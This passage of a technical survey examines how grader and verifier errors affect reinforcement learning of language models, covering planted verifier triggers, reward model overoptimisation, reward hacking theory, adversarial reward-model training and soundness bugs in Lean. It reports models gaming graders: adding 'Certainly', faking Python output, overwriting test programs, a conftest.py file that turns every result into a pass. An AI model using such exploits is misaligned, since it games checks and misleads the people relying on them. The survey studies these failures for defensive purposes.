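If a grader has false positive rate ρ⁺ and false negative rate ρ⁻, a wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. The difference is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, which statisticians call Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group average, which cancels the constant offset ρ⁺, so J sets the strength of the training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a further factor. J is about 0.50 for the language model that had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500, and about 0.90 for the rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives and no false positives.

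*Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that when J is positive, grading errors mostly slow training without changing where it ends up. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse, so more computing power doesn't help in either case. The kind of error still matters at a given J. In Gupta and Joshi's results for code at J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

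Some models tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4. J therefore doesn't fully predict whether training will succeed, even when the errors are random.

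Real graders' errors may also cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on responses to the same question, though differences in question difficulty may explain part of it.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A systematic error depends on a feature of the response, such as a keyword or format. The model can learn to produce that feature, so the error rate can change during training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted both kinds of error in an otherwise perfect verifier and used it to train two models on sums of decimal numbers. The table shows the share of new problems each model then solved on a single attempt (pass@1).

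| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers in a common notation | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

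When the trigger was "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working. Once nearly every response contained it, nearly every response passed, so the advantages vanished and learning stalled. When the trigger was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, instead of doing the arithmetic, and performance collapsed.

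Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They take all responses that contain the trigger before training, calculate what their advantages would be under a perfect verifier, and average them. A positive value means that these responses tend to be better than the rest. The team then made many three-word phrases into triggers, one per training run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

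| Trigger phrase | Share of responses with it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases are about equally bad signs, but the common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating the prompt, while the rarer one disappeared before the model could exploit it. An audit that measured only the verifier's overall error rate would miss this difference. In another test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse.

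A model may not learn an exploit that works only some of the time. When the verifier accepted "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't collapse completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier, probably because correct arithmetic eventually passes far more often. Blocking half of the attempts would barely hinder an attacker who can try again, but it may be enough to keep a model from learning the exploit during training, provided that the model can earn reward by doing the task properly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the model first failed to tamper with its evaluator, stopped trying, and later succeeded. This happened most readily where legitimate rewards were scarce.

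Systematic false negatives usually do less harm, because the model can learn to avoid them. When the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo instead inserted repetitive English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

Ordinary graders have exploitable errors too. Five of ten training runs on MATH against one judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses that became fixed within about 170 steps. A program that checked answers to logic puzzles remained reliable for longer, but after about 250 steps its reward began to diverge from true performance because the model was listing answers instead of finding the rule behind them. Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence that a grader will withstand training. One reward model that graded individual steps of reasoning withstood gradient-based attacks, but a policy trained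 against it learned to exploit it.

### Overoptimisation

Unlike a pass/fail grade, a reward model's score has no natural maximum, so a policy can keep raising it long after its responses have stopped improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of responses. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and tracked how the gold model's score changed.

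They tried two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the small model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the small model's score is the reward. To measure how far either method moves the distribution of responses from its starting point, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and set d = √KL. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

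- best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases, the gold score rises and then falls, while the small model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n peak is at d = α/(2β). Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance.

For best-of-n, KL equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n, from about 2.4 at n = 1,000 to about 3.2 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores well when they tested it on runs up to n = 60,000.

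Larger reward models and more preference data made the gold score hold up better. To the researchers' surprise, a larger policy didn't overoptimise more, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty, which developers often add to keep a policy close to its starting point, acted like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL, although the researchers warned that this result could depend on their settings.

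Independent, normally distributed noise in the scores doesn't explain the decline. If a small model's score is the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed with the same variance, then when a policy raises the model's score by two points, the gold score rises by one point on average. The other point is noise, but quality never falls. Explaining the decline requires either noise with a different distribution or another kind of error, such as errors that occur mainly in unusual responses.

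Later studies found the same general pattern but don't agree on one formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The curve for reinforcement learning fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proposed a new law that includes the amount of preference data, which fitted their results better than the alternatives they tried (R² of 97% to 99%). All of these studies use a model in place of human judgement, so they can't reveal errors that this model shares with models trained to imitate it.

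### When a proxy can't be hacked

A better reward model only delays the decline. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, under broad conditions, optimising any imperfect reward can eventually work against what its designers want.

They consider environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value under a reward function is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted. Two reward functions, such as the true one and a proxy for it, are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair of policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable. The theorem states:

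*In any such environment, if the set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on it are equivalent on it.*

A trivial reward function gives every policy in the set the same value, and equivalent reward functions rank the policies identically. If an open set contains a policy, it also contains every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities.

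The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy is expected to take that action there. Each reward function therefore has a direction of steepest improvement in the space of these expected visit counts. If two reward functions have different directions, some step improves one value and worsens the other, and in an open set that step can be made small enough to stay inside the set.

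Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the proxy is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a set of rooms that the owner values less. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. A policy that cleans only the attic half the time, and otherwise cleans nothing, scores 0.5 under both rewards. The proxy ranks it above cleaning only the kitchen, which scores 0 under the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

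The theorem also covers a single task graded pass or fail, if each possible submission counts as an action and every probability distribution over submissions is allowed. In that case, a grader that passes some submissions and fails others is unhackable, on this definition, only if it agrees with the intended standard on every submission.

The theorem still applies if we consider only the set of all policies whose proxy reward is within a fixed margin of the best possible, or only the set of all almost deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. It doesn't apply to finite sets, such as the set of all deterministic policies. For these, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has a non-trivial unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts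 don't all lie on a single line. Neither version makes such a proxy easy to find or guarantees that it is useful.

Either result is possible for infinite sets without an open subset, and the policies a language model can represent probably form such a set. The model has billions of parameters, but there are vastly more possible texts, so its parameters can't adjust the probability of every continuation separately. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a particular model can hack a particular grader.

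Training on a hackable proxy may never find the bad policy. The definition counts any reversal, however small, including harmless ones, such as when a policy that would do enormous good has a low proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict one, which requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy and calls it hackable only if optimising it fully produces a policy worse than the base policy. Imperfect rewards can be safe by that standard, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a proof that its repaired rewards are.

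### Adversarial training of reward models

If a policy in training finds a reward model's errors anyway, a developer can train another policy to find them first. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, did this with a method called Adv-RM. It uses two reward models, the target and a second one with different training, and relies on their disagreements to find errors without human labels:

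1. Reinforcement learning trains an attacker to write responses that score well with the target and very badly with the second model. A response must score above the target's average for ordinary responses to the same prompt.
2. A filter keeps only responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. The developer pairs each one with an ordinary response of above-average score and labels the ordinary response as better.
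4. About 1,000 of these pairs join the original preference data, and the developer trains a new reward model from scratch.

The attack worked on some of the best public reward models of the time. People judged about 50 examples for each model and found that 100% of the attacks succeeded on Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on Nvidia's 70-billion model and 79% on Nvidia's 340-billion model. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt. Nvidia's 70-billion model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and its 340-billion model gave high scores to text without punctuation.

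Bukharin and colleagues then ran two rounds of attack and retraining on a smaller reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the attack stopped succeeding. A policy trained against the retrained model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. The whole process took 672 processor hours, three times the 224 needed for standard training. Despite the improvement, the model's score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3 to 84.0.

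The repair has limits also seen in other graders. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made results worse, probably because the attacks were too similar. The method also can't find a bad response that both reward models score highly. And a different attacker might still succeed, as new strings did against the judges that Li and colleagues had retrained. Even so, that retraining prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused in training, so an incomplete repair can still be good enough for a particular training run.

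### False positives that did not spread

Some grader errors stay harmless even when nobody fixes them. Zhang trained a small model on 250 exercises from MBPP, using the original tests (an average of about three per exercise) as the reward in one set of runs and the extended suite (about 105 per exercise) in another. Everything else was the same, and he preregistered the main analyses.

The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new exercises, the model trained with the stronger tests finished only 0.20 points ahead, and the 95% upper limit on that lead was 0.75 points. The share of false positives among the rewarded programs reached its usual level within the first few steps and didn't grow over 400 steps, or when training continued to 800. Two more models gave broadly similar results, and in one of them the share fell.

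Zhang's audit confirmed that close to half of the rewarded false positives were wrong programs. These errors probably didn't spread because they had so little in common. In the largest group, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. A bug that happens to pass on one exercise earns no reward on the next, unlike a word such as "Certainly", which would work on every question. Zhang stresses that the result covers only models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short training runs.

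Errors tied to particular tasks are also easier to find in advance. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. This count predicted well on which exercises false positives would later earn rewards (rank correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these false positives.

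A model may also fail to exploit a verifier's error because it never encounters that error. When Egashira and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, it never wrote "python", and training went as if the verifier had no error. But when the verifier accepted approximate answers, the same model's performance collapsed at most tolerances. It could already get close to the right answer, so it gained little extra reward by becoming exact.

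Which grader errors a model learns to exploit also depends on its previous training. In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, policies could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also trained six models on recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained this kind of cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps and their true performance collapsed, while Llama-3.1-8B and the others cheated little or not at all. If a developer reuses a grader with a stronger or differently trained model, the new model may exploit errors that the earlier one didn't.

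### How often training needs a trusted check

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using a perfect verifier would prevent the damage. Where the planted error had caused a plateau, using the perfect verifier on one step in ten was mostly enough, and the model kept improving, though more slowly. With the "python" trigger, sparse checks only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required a perfect verifier on every second step.

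In most of these runs, the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both verifiers. The flawed verifier then passed everything, so all the useful learning came from the trusted steps. For sums of decimals, a trusted check is easy to run, but where it requires an expert's time, running it on half of all training steps would defeat the purpose of an automatic grader.

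Choosing carefully what to check may reduce the amount of checking needed. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

The reward can rise while correctness falls, so it gives little indication that a policy is getting worse. Moya and colleagues work out the conditions under which this happens. The trusted check on correctness must also hold up against the responses the policy learns to produce. In another study in the survey, policies trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict produced responses that fooled the stronger judge the researchers used as their gold standard.

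## Proof checkers and verified compilers: where errors remain when the checker is exact

An ideal check for programs would be impossible to fool. It would read the submitted code and decide whether it is correct, instead of running it on a few inputs. In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no such check can work for every program.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on whether the program finishes on each input and what it outputs if it does. Sorting every list correctly is such a property, but containing a loop isn't, because two programs can behave identically when only one of them has a loop. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

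No procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Given any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its own input with correct code. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P stops on x, because otherwise it never reaches the sorting code. A procedure that could decide whether any program sorts correctly could therefore also decide whether any program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

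The theorem allows procedures that are right about most of the programs people write, that sometimes return "don't know", or that make errors in only one direction. It also allows proofs about individual programs, so someone may well prove that a particular program sorts. A designer can avoid the problem in several ways by limiting what the grader has to decide.

One way to make a grader exact is to test the program on every input in a finite set, with a time limit for each. A function of two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 inputs, and a computer can try them all in well under a second. A function of two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19, which would take 585 years at a billion inputs per second. The program must also behave the same way every time, so the grader has to stop it from reading the clock or saving data between runs.

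A designer can also restrict what people may submit. Suppose a sorting program may contain only a fixed sequence of instructions of the form "compare positions 3 and 7, and swap the numbers if the larger comes first". Such a program sorts every list of ten numbers if it sorts every list of ten zeros and ones, a result known as the zero-one principle. There are 1,024 lists of ten zeros and ones, so 1,024 tests establish correctness on infinitely many lists. However, the grader rejects all sorting programs written in any other way.

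The most flexible option is to require the submitter to supply a proof along with the program. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical. This requirement eliminates false positives but creates false negatives, because the grader rejects correct programs submitted without a proof.

Linux lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system after checking that they are safe. This check rejects some safe programs, so recent systems let users attach a proof of safety when a program fails the check. *Keel* (2026) formalised one checker for these proofs and found 13 bugs in it, including invalid rules and proof steps that it silently skipped. The researchers then wrote a replacement, proved it correct in Lean, and measured it as 1.3 times faster overall.

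### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof is an expression that has that type. Here is a complete proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The assumption h is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. The expression after ":=" makes a new pair with the two parts in the opposite order. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, checks that h.2 proves B and h.1 proves A, so the new pair proves "B and A", as the theorem requires. The kernel would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because its first part proves A where the theorem requires a proof of B.

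For long proofs, people and models instead use commands called tactics, such as "simplify", which other parts of Lean turn into a full expression. That software is large and has bugs, but a bug in a tactic normally just produces an expression that the kernel rejects. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large collaborative proof effort, describes the kernel as the smallest and most trusted part of Lean.

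If Lean's kernel works correctly, an accepted proof guarantees that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. The guarantee covers every case the statement covers, even if there are infinitely many. A grader still has to confirm that the submission proves the assigned statement and adds no axioms. Otherwise a submitter could declare the theorem as an axiom and then cite it.

### Proving the wrong statement

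Suppose a problem asks for a proof that every prime between 10 and 20 is odd, and someone translates it into Lean like this:

```
theorem odd_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime)
    (h1 : p < 10) (h2 : p > 20) : Odd p
```

The two inequality signs are the wrong way round. No number is both below 10 and above 20, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A valid proof needs only h1 and h2, not the fact that p is prime. The same argument would prove that p is even. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous, and the kernel correctly accepts it.

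A subtler case appeared in CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. One problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period in Lean. This made the assumptions contradictory, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the formal version.

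Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman described this case in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) and searched for others in five Lean benchmarks. Some of their programs look for suspicious patterns in a statement, try to prove each one harmless, for example by showing that a divisor can't be zero, and report it only if that attempt fails. Other programs look for numbers that make the statement false, try to derive a contradiction from its assumptions, or search for added axioms.

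The search produced 4,833 findings. Many of them arise because Lean gives every operation a result, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. These are the main kinds:

| Finding | What happens in Lean | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Division by something that might be zero | 2/0 = 0 | 1,518 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 2 − 3 = 0 | 796 |
| Function used outside its usual domain | √−1 = 0 | 540 |
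| Division of integers | 1/4 = 0 | 538 |
| Added axiom | A submission can cite it without proof | 199 |
| Counterexample | The statement is false | 79 |

One problem in the paper defines P = t² − 12t + 180 for whole numbers t from 1 to 6 and asks when P is 160. The answer is t = 2. But the formal version uses natural numbers, where subtraction can't go below 0, so 4 − 24 becomes 0 and P comes out as 180. The statement "P = 160 exactly when t = 2" is then false, and no model can prove it.

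The total of 4,833 doesn't measure how many problems are wrong, because the researchers examined 13 versions of the benchmarks, seven of them versions of miniF2F, and counted a problem again in each version where it appeared. Many findings are also only warnings. When the researchers labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand, 42 were real. Only 398 findings came with mechanical proof of a fault, and half of these were the added axioms, all from ProverBench.

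Faulty formal statements can raise or lower scores. Two proving models solved none of 20 problems whose statements had proven faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three of the problems and the other solved two. A formal statement can also be easier than the original problem. One Olympiad problem requires solvers to prove an inequality and find when its two sides are equal, but a widely used formal version requires only the inequality. Correcting such statements in ProofNet, a set of textbook exercises, lowered models' scores.

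Proof-writing models sometimes reveal these errors. Aristotle, an AI system from Harmonic, solved a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof.

Finding the rest takes judgement about what a problem means. Ammanamanchi and colleagues had language models look for mismatches in 92 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 87% of the known errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers also told an AI reviewer that it could test definitions by proving or disproving special cases. This would expose the error in the example about primes, because the reviewer could prove that p is even.

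Human auditors make mistakes too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list a linear algebra exercise whose formal version omits the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, and they write that the result depends on that condition. But the result holds in every vector space, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's mathematics library assumes. The formal statement is therefore more general than the exercise and still true.

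The same risk arises when a model translates each submission just before grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that translates answers into formal statements and then proves them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Faults in the kernel and around it

A grader built on Lean can also pass a proof that the kernel never checked. The apply? tactic searches the library for a theorem that finishes the proof and inserts a placeholder if it finds none. Before version 4.20.0, a certain additional error made Lean stop before the kernel check without giving the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that at least three proofs claimed for the 2025 model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this fault.

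The kernel has had faults too. In July and August 2026, Lean's developers fixed at least six soundness bugs in it. A soundness bug lets somebody prove the statement False, from which every other statement follows.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). An attacker could exploit it only if the submitted code ran in the same process as the kernel. It didn't affect comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest. As with the coding benchmarks, separating the submission from the grader was enough to stop the attack.

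Isolation didn't protect against the next bug. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, which he had used AI assistance to produce. It relied on a flaw in the kernel's handling of certain nested data types. The developers say they released a fix an hour after receiving a report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*). Lean's notes on the fix confirm that the bug also worked against comparator.

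Another safeguard is to check the same proof with a kernel that somebody else wrote. By November 2026, Lean's public comparison of kernels included some written in Rust, Haskell and the typesetting language TeX. The Rust kernel nanoda didn't have the Collatz bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. In August the developers fixed a different soundness bug that was in both kernels. That month they also fixed one that an OpenAI agent had exploited in two ways, and nanoda caught both exploits. Using a second kernel therefore makes an attack harder, though Lean's notes on these bugs show that the kernels' errors aren't fully independent.

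The kernel also depends on the software and hardware below it. The same release fixed a memory error that an attacker with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory could turn into a proof of False, and replaced an arithmetic library with known bugs. A fault in Lean's handling of text let a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem appear as checked in the editor. The security company Trail of Bits produced this "proof", and its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) stresses that the kernel's rules weren't at fault.

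Except for the apply? fault, these exploits had to be built deliberately, so they matter much more to a grader that rewards any accepted proof than to a mathematician checking honest work. AI tools found several of them within weeks, which fits Brady and colleagues' experience that new testers quickly find bugs in "tested" software.

A kernel is small enough, however, that people can try to prove it correct. *Lean4Lean*, a version of the checker written in Lean, comes with a proof that parts of the kernel are correct, and work on that proof exposed a soundness bug. Proving that a program applies Lean's rules correctly is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which implies that Lean's axioms, if consistent, are not enough to prove their own consistency.

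### Random programs and a verified compiler

Compilers provide good evidence of what proof adds to testing. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and like a grader, it has to handle whatever people give it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years testing 11 of them with Csmith, a generator of random programs in the language C:

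1. Csmith writes a random program to which the C standard gives exactly one meaning. It has to avoid 191 kinds of operation whose result the standard leaves undefined.
2. Several compilers translate the program.
3. The tester runs each version and compares a checksum of the program's variables at the end.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the one in the minority is the suspect.

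Comparing the outputs of several compilers avoids the test oracle problem, since nobody has to know the right output in advance. It works as long as the compilers don't all make the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, whereas judges in Kohli's panel did make the same mistakes.

Testing with Csmith found more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. As developers fixed the bugs that Csmith found, LLVM's mistranslation rate on a million random programs fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. But the lower rate may not reflect bugs that Csmith can't find.

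One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found errors in CompCert too, but in different places than in the other compilers. Six were in the unverified front end. One version evaluated "−1 ≤ 1" as false in certain expressions because it treated the numbers as unsigned. Two more came from a gap in the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The proof was valid for the processor as described, and a tool that runs after the compiler caught the oversized numbers.

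In the middle part of the compiler, which rearranges and optimises the code, Csmith found bugs in every other compiler and none in CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. After the front-end bugs were found, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the kind of conversion that had gone wrong.

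CompCert does less optimisation than GCC or LLVM, so there are fewer places where bugs can occur. This can't fully explain its clean record, because Csmith also found mistranslations with optimisation switched off, two in GCC and nine in LLVM. The record doesn't cover floating-point numbers, recursion or several other features that Csmith doesn't generate. For the features it does generate, the proof seems to have removed a class of errors that testing kept finding in other compilers.

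Later work shows a similar division. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a programmer tested a verified version of the compression software zlib with random inputs. According to the extract on jmason.ie, 105 million runs revealed no memory errors in the application's own code, but they did reveal two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that all compiled Lean programs use.

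Proving software correct still takes a lot of work, even when AI agents do much of it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small teaching operating system. The proof took 102 days and 1.6 million lines to verify 6,657 lines of code, or about 240 lines of proof per line. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the processor. The result still depends on the proof checker and the hardware model being correct, and on whether the final theorem is the right one.

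### Which work an exact checker can grade

Exact checking requires a standard that someone can write down completely, and evidence of everything the standard mentions. A theorem with a carefully reviewed formal statement meets both conditions. So do a sudoku, which a short program can check against the rules, and a program that must never write outside its own memory.

Even a precise requirement may leave out something important. A theorem in slides from Lean (2026) states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. This guarantees that no data is lost, but a program that copies its input unchanged also satisfies the theorem. Making files smaller requires a separate condition on size, which may be easier to check on typical files than to prove.

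Many coding tasks can be partly verified by proof. For a SWE-bench issue, one might prove that a fix never causes a particular crash. But if the issue doesn't specify how the program should behave instead, the proof can't determine that either. On KernelBench, a proof could in principle show that a submission computes the same function as the reference program, but its speed would still need measuring. Secure file deletion can't be proved as long as the verifier can't observe the disk.

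Nobody has a formal definition of good prose or a helpful answer, so the difficulty in checking for them arises before Rice's theorem becomes relevant. A designer can replace the missing definition with a rule such as "under 200 words, with two sources" and check that perfectly, but a useless answer can follow the rule. An exact checker can still do parts of the grading, such as confirming that a quotation appears in its source or that a column of figures adds up. A judge or a person still has to decide whether the quotation supports the argument.

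## What the cases share and where they differ

Apart from the exact checkers, most of the graders in the eight cases still had errors after repair. The table shows one repair from each case. Known attacks are those found before the repair, and fresh attacks come from a new search or a new attacker afterwards.

| Grader | Attacker | Patch | Errors left against known attacks | Errors left against fresh attacks | Correct work lost |
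|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large programs | Testers and fuzzers | A repair for each fault found | None, if the repair works | Failure rate falls roughly as k/t | Not measured |
| Image classifier with MeanSparse | AutoAttack, then an adapted attack | Adversarial training and a filtering step | 24.7% of images | 26.9% of images | 7.9 points of ordinary accuracy in the 2017 network |
| Tests of SWE-bench Pro | Audits, then Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 391 tasks repaired, 89 dropped | Not measured | 23 of 100 tasks | Not measured, though many repairs aimed to reduce it |
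| Verifiers of ten agent benchmarks | BenchJack | Code changes by a second agent | Almost none | At least half the original rate on six; under 10% on the other four after three rounds | Not measured |
| Verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks | Claude Opus 5 | A sandbox and 15 iterations of repair | 5.2% of attempts | 12.1% of blind attempts, 63.1% of verifier-aware ones | 1.9 points |
| Master-RM, a judge | Ten hand-collected responses, then an automated search | Retraining with 20,000 truncated solutions | 0.1% | 2.3% to 9.6% of problems | None visible on a public test |
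| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | A policy trained to exploit it | Two rounds of retraining | Not reported separately | The same method fails; others untested | None visible on RewardBench |
| Lean's kernel | People with AI tools | A fix for each bug | None, if the fix works | At least six soundness bugs fixed in two months | Correct work that comes without a proof |

Fresh attacks succeed more often than known ones wherever there are percentages for both. The rows count different things, so they can't be used to rank the graders. Only the Terminal-Bench study measured known attacks, fresh attacks and lost work on the same tasks.

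That study also shows why testing with known exploits is a poor guide to the errors that remain. A list of published exploits helped Opus 5 on the original tasks. But after Zeng and colleagues moved the grader to a sandbox, all three attacking models did worse with the list than without it, probably because it led them to try methods that no longer worked.

### Seven causes of continuing error

- **Many rare faults.** Large programs have faults at every level of rarity, and the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests were similarly varied.
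- **An attacker with a limited repertoire.** When Zeng and colleagues hid the verifier's code from the attacker in their loop, Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks still succeeded 91.2% of the time after 15 iterations, compared with 63.1% in the full loop. BenchJack has a similar weakness, because one coding agent did both the attacking and the patching.
- **A patch that removes an instance and leaves its cause.** SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading, so a submission can't simply rewrite them. But Wang and colleagues describe a nine-line file, conftest.py, that a submission can add. The testing software loads it automatically, and it changes every result to a pass. The submission and the tests still share a container. Retraining a judge on particular strings can leave the cause in place in the same way.
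- **A patch that adds faults.** One KernelBench patch ran each timed trial in a new thread, to stop submissions from doing their work in the background. According to Zhong and colleagues, this broke correct programs that set up their own connection to a mathematics library in one trial and reused it in the next. Opus 4.7 often wrote such programs, which is why so few of its honest attempts passed at iteration 11.
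- **An optimiser that moves to the next best exploit.** If a patch blocks the most profitable exploit, a policy in training or a deliberate attacker looks for another. This happened repeatedly on the KernelBench averaging task, and reward models face the same pressure.
- **A property the grader cannot observe.** The verifier for secure file deletion can't tell whether anyone overwrote the file. A task about copying a disk image looks similar but is easier to repair. The agent gave the same file a second name, and the verifier found two files with identical contents. A better verifier could change one and see whether the other changed too.
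- **A standard never fully stated.** Zhong and colleagues' list of KernelBench exploits includes leaving out a calculation that has no effect on the result. The output is correct and the program is much faster, so a good programmer might do the same. Many SWE-bench issues leave similar questions open, as does almost any essay question.

More testing of the same kind helps with rare faults, and a different attacker helps when the first one stops finding new attacks. Grading a property that can't be observed requires new evidence, and where the standard is unstated, somebody has to decide what it should be. A developer can't tell from a falling attack success rate which of these problems remains.

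### The argument from patch resistance

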